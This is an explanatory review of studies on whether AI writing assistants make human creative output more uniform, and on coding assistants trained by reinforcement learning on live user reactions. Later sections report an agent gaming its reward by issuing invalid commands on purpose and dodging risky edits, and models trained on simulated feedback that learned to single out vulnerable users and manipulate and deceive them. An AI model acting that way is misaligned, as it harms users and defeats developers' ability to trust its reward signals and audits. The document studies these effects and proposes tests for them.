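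The largest study outside the laboratory, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four American universities before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied and their themes less distinctive. The choice of measure therefore matters, because the next word in these essays might be harder to predict while the theme would be easier. Comparing different years can't rule out other changes among applicants, although a controlled experiment also found that AI use made ideas more alike.

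### Which part of the work the AI does

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied how diversity changes as more people adopt the same assistant. They asked people to write very short stories or explain strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. People working alone suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, a huge cloud, and an artist erasing an illusion, while three answers from the AI all involved dark matter.

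Let x be the share of people who use the assistant, and measure diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If D_H is the average difference between two unaided answers, D_A between two assisted answers, and D_HA between one of each, then

D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA.

The last term explains why some use of AI can increase diversity. Suppose D_H is 0.60, D_A is 0.50 and D_HA is 0.65. Diversity rises from 0.60 to about 0.61 when a quarter of people use the assistant, because it adds answers that people would rarely give. It returns to 0.60 when half use it, and falls to 0.50 when everyone does. Nguyen and colleagues found several curves that peaked at intermediate levels of use. They calculated these curves by mixing answers from separate groups, so they don't show how people would respond to one another's use of AI.

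Diversity fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the explanations were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, diversity was lower for both tasks.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about metaphors. AI help reduced diversity mainly when the AI supplied the ideas, and having writers from different language backgrounds remained an advantage only if people kept producing the ideas themselves. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A metaphor is mostly its central idea, so a writer who accepts that idea has little left to vary, while a story leaves more to decide. Nguyen and colleagues also let people request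 new ideas whenever they wanted.

The effect also seems to depend on how much people rely on the AI. In a randomized trial described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users' essays formed a small cluster apart from those written without AI. Essays by people who only asked the AI for advice, or used it like a search engine, stayed closer to the unaided ones. Heavy users also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them. If people chose how heavily to use the AI, some of the difference between heavy and light users may reflect existing differences between the people.

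Developers can also vary the assistant. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their single model with a mixture of five models and many personas, which increased diversity in most of the arrangements they tested. *What AI does to originality*, in the newsletter Rift Dispatch, reports that when a 2025 repeat of Doshi and Hauser's experiment took its story ideas from ten AI personas, the homogenization disappeared. Developers can also have the assistant suggest less of the wording. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) tests an interface that highlights places where an edit might help.

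These remedies suggest that much of the homogenization comes from many people receiving the same few suggestions. If it came from a reward for making users predictable, varying the personas would reduce it without removing the reward that caused it.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several models helps less if they all give similar answers, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed they do. In its best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, and the paper reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver.

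Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the large majority of answers did use the same comparison. Time was also among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made it an unusually favourable example.

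Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline for judging the similarity of answers to the same question. Answers to unrelated questions naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still passed the original study's threshold for strong similarity, because they shared a subject and a format. The original study's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, which contradicts the original conclusion that developers would have to change how they train models.

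Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same questions would be. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made such a comparison by giving the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Individually, the chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than people's.

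Similar answers from models do not show that people have changed. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. That difference could exist even if nobody had used the model or been influenced by it. A model's effect on people depends on how many of its answers they adopt, and some experiments suggest that they ignore many.

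### After the tool is gone

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested this with 460 people who listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. In each practice round, one group saw seven AI-generated ideas, another saw general strategies for generating them, and a control group saw nothing. While the help was available, the three groups' ideas were about equally diverse. People who saw the AI's ideas often preferred their own, even though the AI's were more original on average.

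Everyone then played a computer game for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help. People who had seen the strategies gave less original ideas than the control group, and their ideas were more alike. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the control group in originality. A general method may be easier to apply to a new object than a list of uses for an old one. The effect outlasted the help, but the whole experiment took only about twelve minutes.

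Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for longer. Thirty-one used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, while the other 30 worked alone. At the start, answers were about equally similar within each group, with average similarity scores of 0.35 for the ChatGPT group and 0.36 for the other group. Thirty days after the experiment, when everyone worked without AI, the scores were 0.39 and 0.33. By then, the ChatGPT group's creative advantage had disappeared.

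This is the most direct evidence of a lasting change, but it comes from few people, and the final test had only one task, about uses for a sponge. Thirty-one students form 465 pairs, and each student's answers count in 30 of them. If the statistical test treated the pairs as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT after the experiment, so the result may partly reflect continued use.

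A more recent study by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found less of an effect. Short-term use of generative AI helped people produce designs but did not broadly affect their creative thinking. Among people new to these tools, the ability to produce varied ideas increased relative to that of more experienced users. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs in their combined analysis that the effects of AI persist, but they call the evidence preliminary because few studies tested people again without AI.

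### Code completion trained on acceptance

The experiments so far used finished models, most of them trained on stored text and judgements from paid raters. Some companies now train assistants on how users respond to them, which removes the protection that stored data provided. The clearest public account comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab.

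In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that they train the model by reinforcement learning on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company releases an updated model, collects responses and begins the next round of training within about two hours. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

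If suggestions can influence programmers' responses, this reward creates an incentive to make those responses more predictable. If a programmer's chance of accepting the next suggestion rises from 40% to 80%, the expected reward rises from 0.15 to 0.55. The model gets more reward from a programmer who works in standard patterns than from one whose next edit is hard to guess, because it gets no reward when it makes no suggestion.

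Whether training rewards the model for causing such a change depends on when the effect occurs. Suppose a programmer is about to write a loop but accepts a suggestion to use a library function instead. The model receives the full reward, even though it did not predict what the programmer would have written. Training on live responses counts this immediate influence, unlike retraining the coin's forecaster on recorded tosses. If the accepted suggestion also makes the programmer's next ten edits easier to predict, a reward for the current suggestion alone does not count that later effect. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may credit the model with some later effects.

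The published results do not suggest that programmers changed. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, that is only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions programmers would have rejected, which the reward was meant to achieve.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that other developers can copy. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. GitHub says it also uses reinforcement learning for Copilot's edit suggestions, but this does not necessarily mean that it trains on whether users accept live suggestions.

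### Training an agent on its users' reactions

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a live comparison, the improved version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

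The agent also found unintended ways to raise its reward. At first, the company discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on purpose when it would otherwise probably fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Both times, it raised its reward by avoiding difficult cases, much as a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict.

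Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product, since real users notice when they don't get what they need. If the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument is good for broken commands and missing edits, both of which the company found and fixed, but weaker for gradual changes in users' habits. Programmers who had grown used to the agent's style would keep more of its edits and complain less, which would look the same on these measures as an improvement in the agent.

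In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, using simulated users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, as the reward. Some of these users would approve of manipulative answers. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

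Even such a small group can affect training, because a model that can recognize these users from the conversation can manipulate them without losing approval from the other 98%. If manipulation raised approval among these users from 50% to 100%, average approval across all users would rise by only one percentage point, but training can still favour a gain that small. A check of average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

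The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce a model that exploits its influence over people. It does not show that the model prefers predictable people, because the model was rewarded for approval, and more approval, like more clicks, doesn't always make people easier to predict. The users were also simulated, so the researchers decided who was vulnerable and to what.

### Testing whether live training steers people

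As with recommenders, comparing people with and without an assistant can't show why the assistant affects them. A model that offers typical wording and one that has learned to steer writers could change their text in the same way, so researchers would have to compare models trained in different ways to tell the two apart.

A company like Cursor could do this by occasionally hiding a suggestion and recording what the programmer wrote instead. It could then train two copies of the same base model, one to match these unprompted edits and the other to maximize acceptance. Training would not reward the first model for persuading a programmer to accept something different. Hiding suggestions for 1% of 400 million daily requests would provide up to four million comparisons a day.

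After randomly assigned programmers had used the models for several months, the company could turn off all suggestions for a while and measure how well a third, unchanged model predicted each group's code. If both groups had become more predictable than programmers who had used no assistant, and by the same amount, exposure to typical suggestions would be enough to explain the change. If the group with the acceptance-trained model had changed more, the researchers would still need to check whether those programmers had simply accepted more suggestions. They could adjust how often each model made suggestions until the two groups accepted equal numbers, and then repeat the comparison with new programmers.
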